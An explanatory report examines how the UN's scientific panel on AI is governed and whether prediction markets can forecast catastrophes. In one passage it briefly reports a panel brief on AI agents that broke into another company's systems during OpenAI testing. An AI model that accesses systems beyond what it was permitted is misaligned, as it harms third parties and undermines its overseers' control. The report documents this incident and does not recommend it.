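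This arrangement avoids budget deadlocks like the IPCC's, but it makes the panel dependent on gifts. At the June briefing, Bengio asked the governments attending to help pay for more in-person meetings. He said an earlier one in Madrid had been vital to the report. Members of a panel that depends on gifts may soften a finding about a likely donor without anyone asking them to.

Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work. Multi-year pledges would also help, because a donor could not then punish the panel for one report. Neither measure would give countries that don't contribute a reason to defend the panel. Compulsory dues would give more governments a stake in it, but any of them could then put pressure on the panel by withholding payment.

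Who runs the secretariat also matters. According to Oweke, governments did not want to give that role to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims and competes with other UN agencies for donors. They asked for support from across the UN system instead. The office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but Tucker and colleagues want a formal barrier between the two.

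### Who sets the calendar

The General Assembly avoided a dispute like the one over the IPCC's timetable by writing the AI panel's schedule into its founding resolution. The panel must produce one report a year and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting. It can also publish shorter briefs whenever it chooses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first brief on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is about AI agents that broke into another company's systems that summer while OpenAI was testing them.

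No government can delay these reports by refusing to agree to a date. But the fixed schedule lowers their quality. Ressa said that the members, most of whom had never worked together, wrote the preliminary report in about six weeks. The IPCC's much longer cycle leaves time for outside experts and governments to review its drafts. Bengio told the Assembly that the AI panel might set up a way to consult non-members. Oweke notes that the panel's short briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

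Government review is slow and lets governments apply pressure, but it also makes officials read the drafts. Few ministries will have studied a report that reached them five days before the meeting to discuss it. One remedy would be to fix the dates but give governments and outside reviewers eight weeks to comment on the draft, publish every comment, and treat none as binding. Members would then have to finish drafting earlier, so the evidence would be older when the report came out, a drawback in a field that moves as fast as AI.

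### Who checks the members' interests

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel, but they agreed that it should be independent of technology companies. They required candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep disclosing them. In remarks released by the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that safeguards against conflicts of interest would help keep their advice "impartial and trusted".

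By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies Joelle Barral as a senior director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal research scientist at Microsoft. The UN's *Panel Members* page also lists government among the members' backgrounds. These people serve "in a personal capacity", which means they do not take instructions from their employers, but they still have an interest in their employers' success.

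The Oxford proposal would be stricter, barring anyone currently employed by a government or a company from its main expert committee. Up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group, and companies could advise through a separate council. Morse and colleagues kept these routes open because people in the industry know things about AI systems that outsiders don't. The same is true of people who work in government weapons laboratories or study dangerous viruses, so any panel on catastrophic risk would have to choose how much to involve insiders.

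Disclosing interests does little for the public if only officials see the declarations. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the preliminary report or the documents about the AI panel's organisation. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the AI panel publish its declarations in full and have a committee that can make members withdraw from a discussion. They stress that the gaps are "not evidence of capture". Tucker's co-author Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

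The complaint became more serious in September. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties...* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The article appeared four days after the panel's brief on the OpenAI incident. A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone changed a finding, and the brief was critical, blaming the incident partly on neglect of basic cybersecurity. But if the declarations had been public from the start, the UN could have pointed to them and to the steps it had taken. Instead it had to respond to a journalist's discovery, much as the IPCC did over the Himalayan glaciers.

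Bengio's several roles raise a related problem. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the British government gave notice in 2025 of a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, citing his position as chair of the International AI Safety Report. He has also joined the board of a British-backed research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed but objects that the public record does not show anyone checking how the roles interact. The two leading international assessments of AI also have the same chair, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

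### Does independence produce bolder findings?

The AI panel's first report gives some evidence that governments are not the main reason panels play down extreme outcomes. No government could veto the text, but it still played them down, as the sea-level projections had. Ressa told the Assembly that national differences had not been the hardest part. When 40 scientists must agree, she said, "you build toward the center", and she described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling."

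Tucker and colleagues criticise the result as a "smoothed" consensus. The report states that "no member endorses every point" but does not show who disagreed or about what. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, present competing positions and use calibrated language. On the day of the appointments, Britain's delegate had similarly urged members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. The founding resolution does not address this. Oweke attributes the omission to governments' inability to agree, which left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the rules themselves.

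Caution can also affect how a panel defines its basic terms. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel, in trying to be neutral, defined AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He thinks this obscures who is accountable for the harm. Tucker and colleagues worry that the report gives too much space to catastrophic risk because some of the panel's most prominent members study it. Readers cannot settle either point without a record of how the members chose their definition and priorities.

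Publishing dissent would somewhat weaken governments' commitment to a panel's report, since a minister could always cite the minority. But ministers have not committed to the AI panel's text anyway, so the panel has less to lose than the IPCC would.

### The case against founding one

Some critics think that better rules don't address the real problem. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international advisory panel modelled on the IPCC. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, published afterwards by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued against the panel. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, cited complaints that the IPCC is too pessimistic, that its scientists feel pressure to conform and that governments fill author teams with people who share their ideology. It also feared that companies might eventually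 need an AI panel's approval before they could sell new models.

The UN panel has no such power, and its resolution limits it to assessing research. The evidence on pessimism is mixed, as the disputes over emissions scenarios and sea level showed. The complaint about conformity is stronger, given Ressa's account. That complaint is a reason to publish disagreement, and it would apply just as much to a think tank's panel.

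In an online discussion of the proposed panel on global catastrophic risks, a critic argued that the IPCC developed when governments wanted to cooperate, whereas great-power rivalry and populist hostility to global bodies are now increasing. The critic added that many voters resent international experts, so if the case for controlling AI or preventing pandemics seems to come from them, it may become as divisive as climate policy. The critic wanted individual countries to take the lead instead.

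The proposal's author replied that the IPCC had done little to polarise climate policy and had made the basic science harder to dispute. Opponents of climate action, he said, often make a point of accepting its main findings. He supported national assessments too and thought the two would help each other, but conceded that a global panel would probably be more conservative than a national one. Another reply cited the UN-backed biodiversity panel, founded in 2012, which has avoided this kind of dispute. The critic answered that biodiversity is not a national political issue in the United States, so there was nothing to polarise.

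The evidence on the past favours the author, since the IPCC probably did not cause the American party gap over climate science. But the critic said the danger lay in what such a body represents, however it behaves. The American delegate objected to the AI panel before it had published anything, and she began with the words "With sovereignty in mind". No appointment rule or disclosure form would have answered that objection. However, only one other country joined the United States in voting against the panel, so for now this hostility is a reason to expect trouble in Washington more than worldwide. National assessments could serve as a backup there if they use the same definitions and time periods as the international one.

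### Rules that outlast their founders

The IPCC shows how hard it is to repair a panel once it has been set up. Recent ideas for updating it are modest. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether it should use AI to find studies, help draft assessments and answer readers' questions about them. They leave government approval in place because they think its main value is the shared view of the climate that scientists and officials negotiate, which governments then seldom question in the UN climate talks.

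Their paper, co-written by Oliver Geden of the German research institute SWP, does predict new pressure on that procedure. In one scenario, outside groups with their own agendas use AI to produce "shadow versions" of IPCC reports from the same literature. Readers could also have AI compare each approved summary with the underlying chapters and list every departure. Within hours, that would expose cuts like those made in Berlin, though it would not restore them.

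Even a policy on the use of AI would need the consensus of the IPCC's member governments. Any government that benefits from its veto over the summary can therefore block a reform that would end that veto. A new body could realistically adopt the two-thirds rule or the dissenting footnote, but the IPCC is very unlikely to.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the opposite problem, because the General Assembly can easily take away its freedom. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, and could add an approval step or let the panel lapse. The panel's next annual report will go to a meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Its members will therefore be finishing their first full assessment a few months before the governments they advise can decide whether the panel continues.

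## How do prediction markets work, and do they beat experts?

Unlike the members of a panel, who have to agree on a text, traders in a prediction market only have to bet. In direct tests, markets have done better than written expert reports and simple averages of people's forecasts, but carefully run forecasting polls have matched or beaten the markets. Most of these tests used questions that settled within a year.

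### How a trade moves the price

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens is selling for $0.20, and a trader thinks the event is 30% likely. She expects each contract to pay $0.30 on average, a profit of $0.10. She buys the cheapest contracts first, and the price rises as they run out. She stops when the price reaches $0.30, or earlier if she doesn't want to risk more money. Someone who thinks the event is 10% likely expects to profit by selling, which pushes the price back down. The final price therefore depends most on the people who bet the most.

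A prediction market works only if somebody takes the other side of a trade. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, imagine a policymaker who opens a market on a bird flu outbreak. Few people will bother to trade where few others do, and anyone who posts an offer gives away information with little chance of gaining from it. More fundamentally, when one trader's gain is always another's loss, a stranger who is eager to take the other side may well have better information, so a cautious trader should stay away.

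Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed solving both problems by having a sponsor pay for an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell. The sponsor expects to lose money, so traders as a group can expect to gain. With the program to trade against, even a single trader can move the price.

### Hanson's scoring rule

The program relies on a scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to the outcome that happened. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a rule that lets anyone replace the current estimate with a new one. That person receives b × ln(new probability ÷ old probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that happens and b is a number the sponsor chooses. The payment is negative if the change lowered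 the probability of that outcome. A trader who believes the current estimate is wrong maximises her expected payment by changing it to the probability she believes is right.

In practice, traders buy shares that each pay 1 if a particular outcome happens. If qᵢ is the number of shares sold so far in outcome i, the program calculates

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

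A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it, and pᵢ is the new price of outcome i. The prices of all outcomes always add up to 1.

For a question with two outcomes, "yes" and "no", and b set at 100, both prices start at 50% and C starts at 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. If a trader buys 100 "yes" shares, C rises to 131.3, so she pays 62.0, and the price of "yes" rises to 73.1%. She gains 38 if the event happens and loses 62 if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance is 73.1%, she expects a profit of about 11, and any further share would cost more than she thinks it is worth. The table shows what happens as traders buy more "yes" shares.

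| "Yes" shares sold | Total paid by traders | Price of "yes" | Sponsor's loss if "yes" happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50 | 28.1 | 62.2% | 21.9 |
| 100 | 62.0 | 73.1% | 38.0 |
| 200 | 143.4 | 88.1% | 56.6 |
| 300 | 235.5 | 95.3% | 64.5 |

The sponsor's loss is the same whether one person buys the first 100 shares or two people buy 50 each. *LOPMM* (2026) gives this loss as b × ln(closing price ÷ opening price) for the outcome that happens, however many trades take place. If N outcomes start at equal prices, the loss can't exceed b × ln N, which is 69.3 here. A larger b makes the market more liquid but raises the maximum loss. With b at 1,000, the same 100 shares would move the price only to 52.5%, but the sponsor could lose 693.

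For rare events, the sponsor's possible loss depends heavily on the opening price. If a sponsor opens a market at 1% with b at 100, the maximum loss is about 1 if the event doesn't happen and 461 if it does. A sponsor who believes the 1% figure has a maximum expected loss of 5.6, but has to keep 461 in reserve.

People who can trade more than once have less incentive to be honest. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban 2018) gives an example in which an expert receives one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public receives one on Monday. Every clue is wrong by the same unknown amount, some too high and some too low, so anyone who sees one of each can work out the exact answer. If the expert reveals Sunday's clue by trading on it, there is a 50% chance that the public will have the answer on Monday, before she can profit from it, so she does better to hide the clue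 until Tuesday. Under the logarithmic rule, this problem disappears if traders' clues are independent of one another once the outcome is known, but experts who read the same studies rarely have independent evidence.

Traders may also fail to infer from the price what others know. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, describe a laboratory market on the order in which three genes activate one another. When each trader held private evidence, the price failed to reflect the combined evidence correctly in half the cases. It matched the correct probability every time when the experimenters made all the evidence public. A market on a complicated scientific question may therefore work better if experts also publish their evidence, as a panel would.

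### Intelligence reports against a market

The closest thing to a test of a panel against a market comes from the US intelligence agencies, which ran an internal prediction market in which thousands of participants traded for points. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market's prices with 41 reports, each of which gave the agreed judgement of experts from several agencies. They turned passages in the reports into 99 questions and posted these on the market. Because the reports used words rather than numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied.

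The market was off by 30 percentage points on average and the reports by 42, partly because the reports were vague. On 22 of the 83 questions for which at least two analysts gave an estimate, their readings of the same report differed by 50 points or more.

The traders had one unfair advantage, because the questions appeared on the market 13 to 237 days after the reports. But the market's lead shrank from 17 points for the shortest delays to 2 points for those over 50 days, whereas it should have grown with the delay if newer information explained the result. The readers also estimated what each report implied in light of current events, but this reduced the reports' error only to 39 points.

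Neither the market nor the reports were accurate in absolute terms. Events the market put at 60–80% happened in 4 of 15 cases, and events the reports put in that range happened in 8 of 24. Stastny and Lehner's counts imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering 0% every time would have been off by just 18 percentage points on average. Always answering 0% would never warn of any event, and this measure of error favors extreme answers, but the comparison still shows how strongly both sources overestimated the chance of dramatic events.

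In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) objected to how the analysts turned the reports into probabilities. They had forecast each question themselves before reading the report on it. Mandel found that these personal forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they later read into the reports, and argued that the study had really compared the market with five analysts. He also compared Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The market scored 0.188, the analysts' personal forecasts 0.194 and the reports 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

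Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that any two sets of forecasts of the same events will be correlated. Somebody who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's forecast will produce two similar lists, because both are higher in summer. To allow for this, they compared each analyst's reading of the reports with the other analysts' personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.26, against 0.43 with the analyst's own forecasts, which suggests that personal views explained only about 12% of the variation in the readings. They added that they had set out to judge the reports as readers understood them.

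The reply deals with most of the objection about bias. An official who took probabilities from these reports would have done worse than one who looked at the market. But the reply doesn't affect Mandel's other finding, that analysts working alone, without a market or a committee, forecast about as well as the market did. The study therefore doesn't show that trading improved anyone's judgement, though it does give a panel a strong reason to publish numbers.

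The reports were also useful apart from their forecasts. In 37 cases an analyst read a report and then moved their own forecast away from its conclusion, and in 32 of these the change made the forecast more accurate. The analysts had apparently rejected the prediction but learned from the explanation of what was driving events, which a market price doesn't provide.

### Markets against forecasting polls

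In a forecasting poll, people state probabilities instead of betting, and a formula combines their answers. The largest comparison of the two methods comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the psychologist Pavel Atanasov and his colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a play-money market or to polls, and compared the results on 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls in which people worked in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the average further from 50%.

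Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10–20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. The polls had the largest advantage early in long-running questions, when a government would have the most time to act. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the analysis excluded superforecasters, so the result didn't depend on them.

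A later study, *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), included them and used a market run on Hanson's scoring rule. It compared four groups on 136 questions. The table gives each group's Brier score, on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

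The small difference between markets and polls could easily be due to chance. The difference between superforecasters and the ordinary groups was much larger. Superforecasters had about 21% less error, although the ordinary groups had more than three times as many members. Some superforecasters chose whether to join the market or the poll, so the comparison between their market and poll is less reliable than the earlier randomised one.

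Atanasov and colleagues also tested the scoring rule by randomly assigning more than 1,300 people to a market that used it or to one where each trade needed another trader to take the other side. The scoring-rule market was more accurate, especially on questions that attracted few traders. This supports Hanson's main reason for designing the rule, and it matters here because questions about catastrophic risks may never attract many traders.

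Market prices may not capture everything traders know. In another experiment, traders had to state their own probability before each trade. Combining these probabilities gave forecasts at least as accurate as the prices, and using both was more accurate than using prices alone.

Markets on scientific replication show a similar pattern. The economist Anna Dreber and colleagues let researchers trade on whether new experiments would reproduce published psychology findings. In results published in 2015, the market price was on the right side of 50% for 71% of 41 studies, compared with 58% for a survey of the traders beforehand. The market's advantage mostly disappeared in a larger sample. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time, but the correlation with the results was only slightly higher for market prices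 (0.58) than for average survey answers (0.56). These markets partly support Hanson's idea from 1990, since they show that researchers know a good deal about which findings are weak, but surveys reveal most of that knowledge too.

### Betting on the climate

In *Betting on climate change* (2005), the climate scientist James Annan argued that a climate market would separate real disagreement from posturing. He started from the IPCC's projection of about 0.3°C of warming over 20 years and allowed for errors in that projection and for natural variation. He put the chance that the world would cool at about 5%, and added another 5% in case of a badly timed volcanic eruption. Anyone who thought the 10% total was wrong could bet against him.

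The physicist Richard Lindzen had said the climate was as likely to cool as to warm over that period. When Annan proposed a bet, Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1, which would attract anyone who put the chance of cooling above 2%. Annan concluded that Lindzen's real position was closer to the IPCC's than his public one was. He also listed seven other sceptics who had refused to bet.

Refusing a bet is suggestive but weak evidence of what someone believes. Bettors ask for better odds than they think are fair, and some people dislike gambling or fear looking foolish. A colleague of the sceptic Patrick Michaels replied that their group had offered its bet in 1998 and that Annan had tried to accept it more than five years later, at "halftime". One person on the list, the Russian solar physicist Galina Mashnich, did agree to a bet later in 2005. She and a colleague staked $10,000 that 2012–2017 would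 be cooler than 1998–2003, but it was warmer.

Temperature futures offer better evidence, because traders use them to manage real business risks. An energy company, for example, can buy a contract that pays out if a city has a mild winter. In a 2021 study, the economists Wolfram Schlenker and Charles Taylor compared the prices of such contracts for eight US cities from 2001 to 2020 with climate models and weather records. Prices followed a warming trend similar to the one in the models, and where the models and recent local weather differed, prices were generally closer to the models. This shows that investors with money at stake found the models credible, but it isn't an independent check on the models, because the traders were apparently relying on the scientists' work.

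Mark Roulston and colleagues have run small pilot markets designed for forecasting. According to Brown, such pilots have accurately forecast British rainfall and temperature, wheat yields, El Niño and Atlantic hurricanes. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) notes that one of Roulston's markets forecast the 2024 hurricane season more accurately than other methods did. A single season is a small sample, and all of these forecasts can be checked within months.

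Patrick Brown's employer, Interactive Brokers, wants to extend such markets to the public. His examples include whether wildfires will burn more than a million acres of California in a year and whether the world will breach the 2°C limit by 2040. The IPCC declines to make predictions like the second. Brown thinks a high price on the wildfire contract could prompt agencies to hire more firefighters before the season starts. He also argues that markets let people at both extremes of the climate debate take part on equal terms, so they can no longer say that experts have shut them out.

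### What people actually trade

A shortage of traders and money, which supporters blamed for decades, no longer explains why prediction markets have been of limited use. By 2026 the two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, were handling billions of dollars of trades a month. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market and was later chief technology officer of Metaculus, examined for Asterisk what the public was getting from them. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi went on sport, while more than 80% on Polymarket went on sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections.

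Schwarz started with about 194,000 markets, mostly from January 2024 to March 2026, and found 6,797 that might be useful to people other than the bettors. The most promising were 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in trades. Journalists quote them, and shipping companies and energy traders could use them to follow the 2026 Iran war. They had an earlier success in June 2025. Many Middle East experts dismissed the idea of an American strike on Iran's nuclear sites, but bettors put the chance of one that week at 58%, and the strike went ahead.

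However, a danger has to be well known before it attracts enough bets to produce a useful price. Schwarz found that these markets therefore help people monitor risks but not discover them. Kalshi's early Covid-19 questions attracted an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant took hold, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level by late December 2021, and cases did exceed it. One such miss proves little, since 3% events sometimes happen, but Schwarz found several. No hospital system or health agency seems to have used the prices.

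Other categories were less useful than their totals suggested. Markets that help people interpret economic news attracted $1.25 billion, but 85% of it went on US interest rates, which financial markets already forecast. Markets on AI attracted $25 million, much of it on which company would top a popularity ranking that week. Among the markets on government policy, Schwarz thought the 196 on tariffs were the most useful, because businesses could act on them.

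Markets with more money were not reliably more accurate either. Busier markets were more accurate only among those lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. The potentially useful markets became more accurate until early 2025, then stopped improving.

Schwarz decided which markets counted as useful, and he told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that the data had largely confirmed the view he started with. His count of useful markets also leaves out Kalshi's whole climate and weather category. He thinks chatbots will soon replace markets as a source of forecasts, and he has a commercial reason to think so because he runs a company that sells AI forecasts. None of this changes the figures on what people bet on, which are the strongest part of his case that markets have so far produced few public goods. His main advice to the exchanges was to write better questions.

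Nobody has shown that the big exchanges forecast better than their smaller rivals. Schwarz suspects that Metaculus is more accurate but says he can't prove it, because its questions are harder. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that superforecasters beat Polymarket on central bank decisions. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that Hypermind, a much smaller market, did about as well as those two exchanges across 1,141 questions. Both reports come from companies promoting their own forecasts, but they agree with the independent evidence that skilled forecasters matter more than large sums.

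### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

The tournament questions stayed open for a median of 82 days and covered topics such as elections and Ebola. The results support using a market or a poll to forecast the early steps towards a catastrophe, such as whether two nuclear powers will exchange fire this year or a new virus will reach a given number of countries. A market on a question about 2100 would also have difficulty paying its traders.

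Even on short questions, the tests provide very little evidence about accuracy at low probabilities. Suppose forecasters give a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. If they are right, there is a 37% chance that none will happen. If the true risk of each is only 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that none will happen. Seeing none happen is therefore poor evidence of which figure is correct, although one is ten times the other. The usual accuracy statistics don't reveal this difference. Hypermind's forecasts miss the observed frequencies by less than one percentage point on average, which is excellent for an event with a 60% chance, but an error of one point is as large as the risk itself for an event with a 1% chance.

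Methods that improve ordinary forecasts could also make estimates of catastrophic risk worse. Atanasov and colleagues pushed the average forecasts of ordinary teams away from 50%, using a formula that turns 70% into 78% and 1% into 0.1%. They could check that this adjustment reduced error on questions about elections. For nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, there are too few past cases to tell whether it corrects excessive caution or makes a real danger look a tenth as likely as it is.

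## Can a market price a catastrophe?

An election bet usually pays out within months, but a bet on a catastrophe may take decades to pay, and the catastrophe may kill the winners or make their money worthless. The delay and the risk of a useless payout can push the price in opposite directions, so a reader can't correct for them with a simple adjustment.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a catastrophe happens. Let p be the true probability of the catastrophe, and let s be the share of catastrophes after which a winner can still use the money. Assume that stakes stay locked until settlement and that traders consider only outcomes in which they can use the money.

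Someone who buys at price x gains 1 − x if a catastrophe happens and money still works, which has probability ps. She loses x if there is no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − p. The remaining outcomes don't affect her decision, because her money is worthless in them whether or not she bets. She breaks even when

ps(1 − x) = (1 − p)x, which gives x = ps ÷ (ps + 1 − p)

The seller's gains and losses are the reverse of hers, so the seller breaks even at the same price.

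| Share of catastrophes after which money works (s) | Price if the true risk is 10% | Price if the true risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The contract would sell for 5.3 cents when s is 0.5 even if every trader were honest and knew that the risk was 10%. The price is the probability of a catastrophe given that money remains usable, which is not the probability a government needs. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a more general version of this result and suggests that the problem is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi list no markets on human extinction.

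The result depends on the stakes being locked. Suppose traders would otherwise have spent the money before any catastrophe. A buyer then gives up something of value in every outcome. If the true risk is 10% and s is 0.5, she will pay at most 5 cents. A seller has to put up the rest of the dollar and gets it back only if there is no catastrophe, so he wants at least 10 cents. They can't agree on a price, so the market produces no estimate.

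The formula also assumes that traders agree on p and s, don't mind risk, and value a dollar as much after a disaster as before it. The last assumption is doubtful. An Australian commenter on the LessWrong post expected Australia's government to survive a nuclear war better than almost any other government, but hesitated to bet on such a war because most markets pay in US dollars.

If an AI killed everyone, s would be zero, but the problem is small for some other catastrophes. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most traders alive and probably most banks open, so s might be about 0.9. Extreme climate change would be slow enough for many bets to pay out as it unfolded. Another online post, *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, points out that even a nuclear winter would take time to lead to extinction, and that markets might not collapse at once.

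Separate markets for each danger would therefore rank them wrongly, placing AI far below a pandemic that was no more likely. A single question that covers all causes hides the error. If the total risk were 10%, half from pandemics, with s at 0.9, and half from AI, with s at zero, the contract would sell for 4.8 cents, and the AI risk would contribute nothing to that price. Play money doesn't solve the problem. A reader who raised this objection online had seen people bet against extinction by AI because it meant "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

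### Seventy-four years for three cents

Suppose a contract on a catastrophe by 2100 sells for 3 cents, and a trader is sure it is worth nothing. To correct the price, she has to buy the opposite contract for 97 cents and wait about 74 years to receive $1. Her return is (1 ÷ 0.97)^(1/74) − 1, or about 0.04% a year. According to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), she could have earned 5.295% a year on 30-year US government bonds in late November. If she could keep reinvesting at that rate, her 97 cents would grow to about $44 by 2100.

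The wait for a payout can prevent trade altogether. An exchange creates contracts in pairs, one for each side, and the two buyers must together pay $1. At 5.3% interest, a dollar due in 74 years is worth 2.2 cents today. Even if both buyers were certain of winning, they would together offer only 4.4 cents for a pair that costs $1.

The market can function over shorter periods, but waiting costs one side more than the other. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) summarises an analysis by the economist Werner Antweiler. At a price of 20 cents, someone who bets on the event ties up 20 cents, while someone who bets against it ties up 80. A two-cent error therefore offers a return of about 11% to someone who thinks the price is too low, but only 2.5% to someone who thinks it is too high. Traders have more reason to correct prices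 that are too low than prices that are too high, so unlikely events tend to be overpriced.

Real markets show this pattern. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the now-closed exchange Intrade. Prices were fairly accurate close to settlement, but earlier they were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. In markets with more than 100 days to run, the error was between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points at prices of 20 and 80 cents. This bias makes unlikely catastrophes look more likely than they are, while the missing-payout problem makes them look less likely. The two effects won't reliably cancel, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which is larger.

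Exchanges have tried to fix the waiting problem by paying interest on open bets. Kalshi started doing this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, they were paying 3.25% and 4%, respectively. Too few long-running markets had settled by then to show whether interest improved prices, so Maresca simulated 400 such markets. In each one, ten traders played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model bet on an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Each trader had private evidence about that probability and could put spare cash into a safe asset that paid 4% a year or a risky one that averaged 10%.

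| | Settles in four days, no interest | Settles in two years, no interest | Settles in two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth held in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points of error, about a tenth of what theory predicted, and interest removed about 83% of that added error. Its effect on participation was much larger. But the traders were language models, and Maresca had dropped the cautious ones because they rarely bet. The results are therefore better evidence for the reasoning behind interest payments than for how much people would respond to them.

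Part of the problem remained. The gap between buying and selling prices stayed wide, which makes trading expensive. Kalshi and Polymarket pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader whose contracts fall in price earns less interest while waiting to be proved right. Anyone who would otherwise own shares still gives up their higher return. Two years is also a short wait compared with 74. At 4% interest, the trader in the earlier example would still earn less than she could from government bonds, and she would have to trust the exchange to survive until 2100.

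Interest can't make people learn about rare events, either. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* describes this as the main difficulty, ahead of uncollectable bets, because markets do little to correct irrational beliefs about such risks. Someone who sells contracts on a rare disaster far too cheaply will usually make money for years before the disaster happens, and will look like a skilled trader.

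### Paying the pessimist first

Bettors can get around the missing payout if the one who expects the catastrophe gets the money first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

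The bet solves the payment problem, but it hardly measures the risk. Doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan himself called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. If Yudkowsky had borrowed $100 from a bank instead, he would also have had to repay it only if the world survived, so the better choice is whichever lender charges less, whatever the chance of extinction. That chance doesn't affect Caplan's choice either, because his other investments would also be worthless after the end of the world.

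The terms would be better evidence of the beliefs of a borrower who had no cheaper loan and wanted to spend the money. Ignoring the value of having the money sooner, such a person should accept $100 now and agree to repay $200 later only if they think extinction is at least 50% likely. But Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He was joking that since Caplan always won his bets, getting him to bet on survival might help to save the world.

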